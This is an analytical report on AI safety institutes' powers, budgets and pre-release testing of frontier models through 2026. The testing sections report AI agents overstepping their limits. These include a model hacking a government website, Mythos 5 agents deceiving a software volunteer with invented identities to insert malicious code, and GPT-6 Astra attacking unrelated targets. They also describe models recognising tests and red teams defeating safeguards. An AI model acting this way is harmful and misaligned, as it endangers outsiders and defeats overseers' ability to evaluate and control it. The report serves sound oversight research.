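# Can under-funded, fragmented AI safety bodies have real effect?

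## The bodies, their powers and their budgets

Since 2023, governments have set up bodies to deal with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and research their risks, usually without power to approve or ban them. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. The institutes work alongside regulators with legal powers, mainly the European Union's AI Office, and American state offices that apply their own states' laws. Most of these bodies are small, and each covers one country, state or bloc, while a handful of companies build the models and sell them nearly everywhere. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether such bodies change what the companies do or mostly just observe it.

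### Institutes, regulators and state offices

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before their public release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and has put more than £15m into research grants.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the White House was then planning to bring three of the center's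 senior officials under its own direction.

*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarised a comparison of the early institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest. The British, American and Japanese institutes all focused on safety, sat inside government and had technical staff. They divided their time between research, standards and cooperation with others, and had very little regulatory authority. They depended on good relations with the companies for any access to the models. Critics saw this as a risk of regulatory capture, in which a watchdog gradually comes to favour the interests of those it oversees.

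Araujo, Fort and Guest left the EU AI Office out of that group because its mandate was much broader and stronger. The Office belongs to the European Commission and applies the EU's AI Act, so it deals with developers as a regulator deals with a regulated firm. (A developer, here and below, is the company that trains a model, as distinct from those who put it to use.)

American states have mostly given AI oversight to existing offices. In California, the attorney general enforces the state's frontier AI law and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. New York has placed an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can demand documents and sue over deceptive business practices, whether or not a statute mentions AI. AI is one of many subjects these bodies handle.

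### Frontier models and borders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Legislators need a more stable definition, and they have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model above 10^25, a tenth as much. This measure is convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it.

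AI models are trained in a few places but used almost everywhere. Customers abroad can use a model over the internet while it runs in the developer's data centres. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and copies can cross borders without customs checks.

Harm crosses borders just as easily. In September 2026 it emerged that a rogue OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to the AFP report *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used on the web. Australian officials had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, trained its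 model. In practice, fragmentation means that the body with a stake in the harm is often not the one with influence over the developer.

### A ladder of powers

The powers a public body can hold over a developer can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. The weakest is the power to advise, by publishing findings or briefing ministers, which obliges nobody to act. The next is testing by consent, usually under a voluntary access agreement that lets the body test a developer's models and that the developer may end. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release.

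Stronger powers require a statute, which may allow a body to demand information, order changes to a model or its safeguards, levy fines, or block a release. Using any of these powers costs more than giving advice, because a company that can ignore a report will hire lawyers to fight a fine.

| Body | Advise | Test models | Demand information | Order changes | Fine | Block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
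| UK AISI | Yes | By consent | No | No | No | No |
| CAISSI | Yes | By consent | No | No | No | No |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Yes | By consent | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, by compulsion if necessary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No approval beforehand; can restrict or withdraw a model |
| State offices (California, New York, Illinois) | Not their main task | No | Yes | By asking a court | By asking a court | No |

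The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of these bodies, though they formally belong to the Commission, for which it acts. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and can take the model off the European market. But developers don't need the Office's permission to launch a model, so even these powers can be used only after launch.

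CAISI is among the weakest of these bodies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) complains that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Congress had not written its tasks into law either. Even so, the federal government did restrict frontier models in 2026. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI was part of the Commerce Department and seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline. But the people who knew the model best worked in a different office from those who could block it, and by Transformer's account CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decision.

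The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft in Congress, devotes a section to CAISI and would give the centre somewhat more power. According to Transformer, the centre would license independent auditors, and frontier developers would have to engage one but would not have to follow its recommendations.

The British case suggests that informal standing, which a ranking by formal powers leaves out, matters a good deal. UK AISI has no more power over a developer than CAISSI has. But its findings feed into regulators' work, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A journalist at Transformer judges that it carries more weight across government as a result. Nobody has measured this, but it fits the American episode, in which the centre's technical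 findings reached the decision-makers and seem to have changed little.

### Budgets and staff

Regulatory capacity means the staff, skill, money, information and legal power a body has to do its work. Published funding figures disagree, mostly because some cover one year and others cover several.

The press has published at least four figures for UK AISI's funding. The blog hey.paris gives an initial investment of £100m in 2023. A column in Mint gives a government grant of £240m in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66m. An AFP report in The Straits Times says the government promised £120m more in October 2026. These figures are consistent if only the £66m is annual. The £240m would last a little over three and a half years at that rate, so it is almost certainly a multi-year settlement. The new £120m is additional, but the AFP report doesn't give the period it covers. It would add £30m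 a year, nearly half the current annual budget, if spread over four years, and would almost triple the budget if spent in one.

Estimates of the gap between the British and American budgets also vary. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's $10m a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. It counts about $15m for CAISI's year because CAISI also had a $10m loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to use over two years. Both comparisons are correct, since £66m is about $86m at roughly $1.30 to the pound, which is between eight and nine times $10m and a little under six times $15m.

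The $10m is a maximum rather than a guaranteed amount. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress directed "no less than" $55m to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10m of it to CAISI, in the wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes. The sum had not changed for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27m for the centre, $16m more than its existing base of $11m, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. About $11m of the new money would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5m to research and published evaluations. Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), gave the total as $28m in *NIST Budget Update*, apparently because they included a $1m inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme in CAISI's budget. The House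 Science Committee listed that adjustment separately in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

| Body | Money | What the sum covers | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66m | One year | Over 100 technical staff | Mint (money), DSIT (staff) |
| UK AISI, new pledge | £120m | Period not given | Not given | The Straits Times |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | One year | Under a third of UK AISI's | Transformer |
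| CAISSI, fiscal 2027 request | $27m or $28m | One year, not enacted | 34 more posts | NIST, Gates and Szakal |
| NIST's whole AI programme, CAISSI included | $56m | Fiscal 2026 | 93 posts | NIST |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | Commitment of November 2025 | Not given | hey.paris |

The British staff figure comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department (DSIT, 2026). The EU AI Office and the state offices draw on the budgets of the larger bodies they belong to, so they can't be compared in this way.

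Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by late November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill that funds the Commerce Department in May, on a party-line vote (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November.

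The fiscal year began on 1 October before Congress had passed any of its regular spending bills. A stopgap law runs to 11 December and holds military construction largely at 2026 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same terms apply to the Commerce Department, CAISI is operating on $10m for a fourth year.

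A separate bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20m a year for it, but Congress would still have to provide the money through an appropriations bill. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing in July that the centre needed closer to $100m, FedScoop reported, but he did not get that figure into the bill.

### What the comparison with company spending shows

These sums are tiny compared with the industry's own spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725bn in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. CAISI's yearly appropriation of $10m is about 0.0014% of that, or what the four companies would spend in a little over seven minutes.

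The striking ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the $725bn pays for data centres, and the chips and power to run them, which serve all the four firms' customers, including those who never use a frontier model. Testers also do not have to repeat the builders' work. Checking costs less than building in most trades, as a crash-test laboratory costs less than a car factory. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, testers need access to the finished model, people who know what to try, and enough computing power to try it many times.

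A testing body's budget as a share of industry spending is a poor guide to how much it can do. Britain's institute is the best evidence for this. By the same calculation, its annual budget is about 0.012% of the four companies' investment, yet DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

The absolute sums are more informative, especially about pay. NIST listed 34 posts it wants to add, 31 of them with a salary of either $143,913 or $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the July hearing that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to attract them for "tours of duty" of a few years each. That may well work, since some people will take a pay cut for interesting public work. It also means steady turnover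 in a field where knowledge of last year's models becomes outdated.

Reorganisation can lose a body time that extra funding does not recover. In July 2026, while the British government was setting up a new department for business and science, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned the House of Lords that such changes take 12 months. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that this was the equivalent of "three generations of frontier AI models".

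Computing is the other constraint. NIST set aside about $1.8m of the proposed $16m increase for equipment and $3m for research contracts. Those are modest amounts for work that costs more as models take on longer tasks. If a model works on a task for hours, each test run takes hours, and the tester must repeat it many times to tell skill from luck. A body that cannot afford the runs has to test less or borrow the developer's machines, which makes it somewhat dependent on the company it is examining.

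### What counts as real effect

Whether $10m or £66m is enough depends on what the money should buy. Here, a body has real effect if it changes a developer's conduct, or the harm done, in a way that would not have happened without it. Evidence of such an effect comes in four grades, from weak to strong.

- **Activity:** the body hires staff, signs agreements and tests models.
- **Published output:** it releases reports, standards or testing tools that others can use.
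- **Changed conduct:** a developer repairs a flaw, strengthens a safeguard or delays a release because of the body.
- **Reduced harm:** fewer people suffer an attack, a fraud or an accident than otherwise would have.

Official accounts mostly report activity and output, such as DSIT's figures of 30 models and 100 technical staff. NIST proposes to judge its funding increase by the number of evaluation reports on frontier models that CAISI publishes. The target for 2027 is eight reports with the increase and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2031. CAISI could meet that target every year without any company changing what it does. It could also do useful private work and still miss the target, which is a real possibility because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

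It is harder to show that a safety body has changed a developer's conduct, because developers have many reasons to improve their models. Their own testers find flaws, and customers, journalists and courts also press for improvements. When the UK government announced UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said in the same sentence that safeguards were improving and that the institute was working with companies to strengthen them. Both statements can be true even if the institute did not cause the improvement. The companies that cooperate most may also be the ones that would have taken the most care anyway.

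A finding credited to a named body is better evidence because it ties a particular discovery to a particular model. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. These listings don't show whether the companies' own staff would have made the same discoveries a week later, or what the companies did about them. The absence of CAISI findings is even weaker evidence, because testers may report privately and developers choose what to publish.

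It is hard to tell whether a safety body has reduced harm without knowing what would have happened otherwise. In a Commons debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. This is a fair argument against relying on voluntary testing to prevent that harm, but it is little evidence of the institute's effect on cyberattacks or biological weapons, where it has concentrated much of its testing. Grave events of those kinds are rare, so a year without one does not show whether the institute prevented an attack or nobody attempted one.

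There are only a few developers, and the same institutes, laws and newspapers affect all of them at once, so researchers can't compare a treated group with an untreated one as they would in medicine. They can instead trace individual cases to establish who found a flaw, when the developer learned of it, what the developer changed and whether it had already planned the change. They can also check whether companies behave differently after a body loses something, such as access to a model or permission to publish.

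## Testing models with the developer's consent

Pre-deployment testing gives an AI safety institute its best chance of influencing a developer, because the company can still change the model. The institutes publish some of their findings, and developers describe outside tests in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that they issue at its release. Readers can sometimes use these documents to trace a flaw from its discovery to its repair.

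### From the agreement to the report

Testing begins with a voluntary access agreement. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's AI plan. UK AISI has its own arrangements with the leading developers.

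The developer then gives the testers access to a particular version of the model, usually a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. Customers may later get a different version. The two sides must also agree which protections stay on. Commercial models run behind classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous activity, and UK AISI can disable these as a trusted partner. Testing without the filters measures what the model can do, while testing with them measures how well the safeguards hold, so a good result on one test is little evidence about the other.

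Testers learn more if they can read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but their access to it varies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the private testing organisation Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had not been able to read the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

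Sources disagree about what the UK's AI Security Institute learns about model training. Its researchers receive no information about how developers train their top models, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps the companies describe their general methods but withhold the details.

It is also unclear how long the institute usually gets to test a model. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it may have had the model for longer.

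UK AISI tests a model's capabilities (whether it can carry out a cyberattack), its safeguards (whether a determined user can get forbidden help from it) and its behaviour. Behaviour matters most with agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps without a person directing each one. Testers check whether an agent stays within its instructions when the task gets difficult.

The results go to the developer, and some go to national security agencies. UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private, so the public may see only a blog post or a passage in the developer's system card. The developer then decides whether to fix the fault, add a filter, limit who may use the model or release it unchanged. The institute has no power to stop the release.

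### Cyberattack tests on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, The Indian Express reports. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

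Part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and this cap in effect limited how long the model could work.

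These exercises test single skills, whereas a real attacker has to string many steps together. UK AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the attack in three of them, the first time any model had done so, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

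Two more sets of results followed within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, also completed the Cooling Tower range. No earlier model had completed this range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

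| Model | Expert-level exercises | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 73% | 3 of 10 | Not completed | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | Not completed | Digital Watch, Shah |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Shah |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. So the table does not establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones, or that the newer checkpoint was better than the older one. The average number of steps is probably a better guide, since it also reflects how far the failed attempts got. The percentages need some care too. Mythos Preview's score on expert-level exercises was 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5, not 73%, presumably because the institute had changed the set of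 tasks or added runs.

UK AISI disclosed its test's limits. Its ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Other limits meant the test could understate the danger. The model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token ceiling, so an attacker with a larger budget might have got further. In April, it failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its skill with industrial systems was not tested.

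The evaluation was useful mainly for checking a company's claim about a product that few outsiders could try. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. UK AISI's figures partly support both Anthropic and the sceptics, since Mythos Preview was a real advance in April but a competitor had nearly caught up within weeks.

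Results like this become outdated quickly. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By May the newest models had exceeded even the faster trend.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

In late July, UK AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two. The developers' classifiers were off for all 122 runs, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

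Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to win over the volunteer who had to approve the change. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Scientific American reports that the institute considered the episode the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without specific instructions to do so.

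The one-in-five figure reflects the test's set-up as well as Mythos 5 itself. In some runs, errors in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the range by the intended route. The instructions named the networks it was allowed to attack and several systems it was not, but they did not explain how it was allowed to use the internet, as OpenAI (2026) noted. UK AISI accepts that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. It adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation. The institute is also unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

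Outsiders criticised the testers as well as the models. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had run such agents without any restriction on their network traffic, and thought the outcome entirely unsurprising given that the filters were off too. The institute largely agrees, saying that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the institute noticed the activity only when its general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, three days after it began. The institute is one of the world's best-funded testing bodies, and a smaller one copying its methods could easily have missed the activity.

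The episode mostly changed how the institute itself works. UK AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests to lower safeguards and sets conditions for stopping. OpenAI was also responding to a separate accident at Irregular, a private testing company, so the review can't be credited to UK AISI alone. Anthropic said it planned to study the transcripts of the Mythos 5 runs, but none of these commitments would repair the model.

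### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

By early September the institute had a new test based on recent cases of this kind, and it ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The test checked whether Astra would attack software projects unrelated to its task. Astra was given a simulated cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real systems.

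It did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. This suggests that anyone deploying such a model can remove most of the problem, though not all of it, with a clearer instruction. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting. But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, occasionally after noting in its chain of thought that they were automated. In a separate test, the institute found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

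OpenAI's own tests had produced better results for Astra. Its engineers placed a tempting but forbidden target next to very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, meaning better at acting as its developer intends. UK AISI tested for unsanctioned attacks in its own simulations, and on 28 September it reported that Astra carried out attacks of this kind more often than previous OpenAI models.

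The results are compatible, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still go after another. But someone who had read only the company's tests would have expected Astra to do better than Sol on the institute's test too. This is good evidence that testers who design their own questions are valuable.

The finding did not delay the launch. OpenAI published the institute's main results in the system card and released Astra the same day, 3 September. The institute's comparison with earlier models came out 25 days later. OpenAI did tighten its safeguards around Astra, but it attributed its stricter internal controls to the July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and its new external monitoring to experience with Astra inside the company. It also gave Astra its highest cyber risk rating, Critical, based on what OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls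 "our investigation".

### CAISI's forty evaluations

Much less is public about American testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Commerce Department figures reported by Tom's Hardware. It focuses mainly on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has averaged a little more than one evaluation a month since late 2023, which is a respectable pace for a body with so little money.

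The count shows only that the centre was active. An evaluation might be an afternoon's run of standard questions or a month of attacks by experts, and the count does not distinguish them. It also leaves out how many faults were found and how many the developers fixed. The centre could have filled some of this gap with its own reports, but a month later the administration stopped it from publishing assessments.

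Its joint work with UK AISI is better documented. The British institute lists joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In July 2026 the two bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 and found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading closed American models.

### Faults found and faults fixed

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says the institute is already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and informs companies'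 decisions about deployment.

The numbers behind these claims are imprecise. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the figure at "dozens", citing DSIT's annual report for 2025-26. A count of faults found measures published output, and is evidence that developers changed their conduct only if someone also counts the repairs.

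Xander Davies, who leads a red team (a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses) at the institute, gave the New York Times a more specific account. His team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. He said companies that receive such findings "try to fix it, report something back to us". His description of a working relationship is quite believable, but it comes from the testers, who have an interest in showing that their work mattered.

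The best confirmation comes from the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote the same month that a weakness found by government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. UK AISI also published a post that month on its collaboration with both companies.

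These cases reach the third grade of evidence, changed conduct, because the company itself links the repair to the outside testers. They also show that CAISI, with a small budget and no power to compel, could get a large company to act within a day. It helped that the repair was easy and that OpenAI clearly wanted to make it. Even if the company's own staff would have found the same faults soon afterwards, the testing reduced the time customers were exposed.

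A delayed release would be stronger evidence, since delay costs a developer money. No developer appears to have said publicly that it postponed, restricted or cancelled a release because of an institute's finding. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of its own fears. The American government delayed or restricted several models in 2026, but CAISI played only a minor part in those decisions. Findings shared privately may still have influenced a launch date. Companies have little reason to disclose this, and the institutes have little reason to press them because they depend on the companies' goodwill.

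Developers could settle much of this at low cost by listing in their system cards each fault an institute reported, the date of the report, the repair and the result of a second test. Outsiders could then see what the testing had achieved. Developers could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

### The objection that testing gives false comfort

Sceptics argue that such a test may be worse than it looks, because the company being tested controls so much of it. The developer decides whether to take part, which version to hand over and how much to reveal about its training. The developer or its government can also end the arrangement. UK AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days in September and October 2026. The tests are also narrow. The Astra card warns that the institute examined only a small range of undesired behaviours and could have missed others.

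A clean result means less when the testing was short or cheap. Apollo had three days with Astra, and gave the short window as one reason not to draw much from the low rates of misbehaviour it saw. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that evaluations with smaller computing budgets could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. A poorly funded institute may therefore tend to judge models safer than they are.

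A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this undermines the basis of oversight, which assumes that overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that forcing a company to disclose more will not restore that ability. Rost offers this as a hypothesis based on six cases that he rated alone, so the evidence for it is still limited. Apollo's figures are more solid, although they count only what the model wrote down.

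Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the institute's simulated environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it is confident that the target is fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger. UK AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It is concerned because, in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described a real environment as simulated and then acted in it.

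The charge of false comfort also requires that somebody relaxes because a government has tested the model. The institute's own publications do little to encourage this. They read as warnings, and the Mythos evaluation ends by urging organisations to update their software and control access to their systems. Official publicity is less careful. The UK government's release of December 2025 refers to "making sure these technologies are safe and reliable", which no test described here could do, and which is hard to reconcile with the institute having found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. A minister or a buyer who reads only the release could well become too confident. But the sceptics have not produced a case in which a company dropped a precaution, or a regulator held back, because of a government test. By the standard applied to the institutes, false comfort is plausible but has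 no documented effect on anyone's conduct.

### What government testers add

Defenders of testing reply that nobody else combines independence with this degree of access. Journalists and academics also find faults, but they seldom get to test an unreleased model with its filters off. The institute's record also supports the defenders on expertise. Its red team defeated commercial safeguards within hours, and its test of Astra produced a result that the developer's own tests gave no reason to expect.

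The benefit of classified knowledge is harder to assess. UK AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. People who know how hostile states attack networks, or which step in making a weapon is hardest, should be able to design better tests than people who have to guess. Understandably, neither the institute nor the developers have published an example, so outsiders have to take this benefit largely on trust.

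Repeated testing produces more evidence, and a body that has tested several companies' models since 2023 can make comparisons that no single developer can. UK AISI found, for instance, that one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. A developer with weaker safeguards learns from such a comparison that better protection is feasible. Continued contact also lets testers move on from the finished product to the company's own defences. By July 2026, the institute was running test attacks on the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models.

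Judged by the four grades, the defenders' case is strong on activity and published output, and the fixes of 2025 show some changed conduct. Those fixes all required little of the companies. Testing with consent seems to work well when the developer has not found the fault but would want it fixed. There is no public example of it working when the fix would have meant giving up a launch.

Neither side has much evidence on reduced harm. Repairing a safeguard prevents harm only if someone would have exploited the weakness and could not have got the same help elsewhere. UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a determined attacker who is blocked by one company can try another, or can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. The repairs probably do more against casual misuse, since a little extra difficulty can make people give up. They probably also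 do more against faults specific to one product, such as the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which put that product's own users at risk.

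## Who can take away access, publication and leadership

UK AISI and CAISI have no statutory right to do their work. Each needs permission to see models, to publish what it finds, and to keep its leaders and its mandate. A company, a minister or a foreign government can withdraw these permissions. In 2026, the British institute lost access to at least one important American model, and the American centre lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish.

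### Britain's access to American models

Britain's position still looked secure in mid-June. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Five US senators described these events in a letter to the administration in August 2026 and complained that the negotiations had taken place out of public view.

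Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September, without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

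On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September, but American agencies may have finished testing Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

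ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a September letter about the model the institute could not access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, sent it to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute spoke daily with developers, including Anthropic, and had tested Astra. If Anthropic treated every foreign body alike, it was probably restricting access by country rather than punishing this institute.

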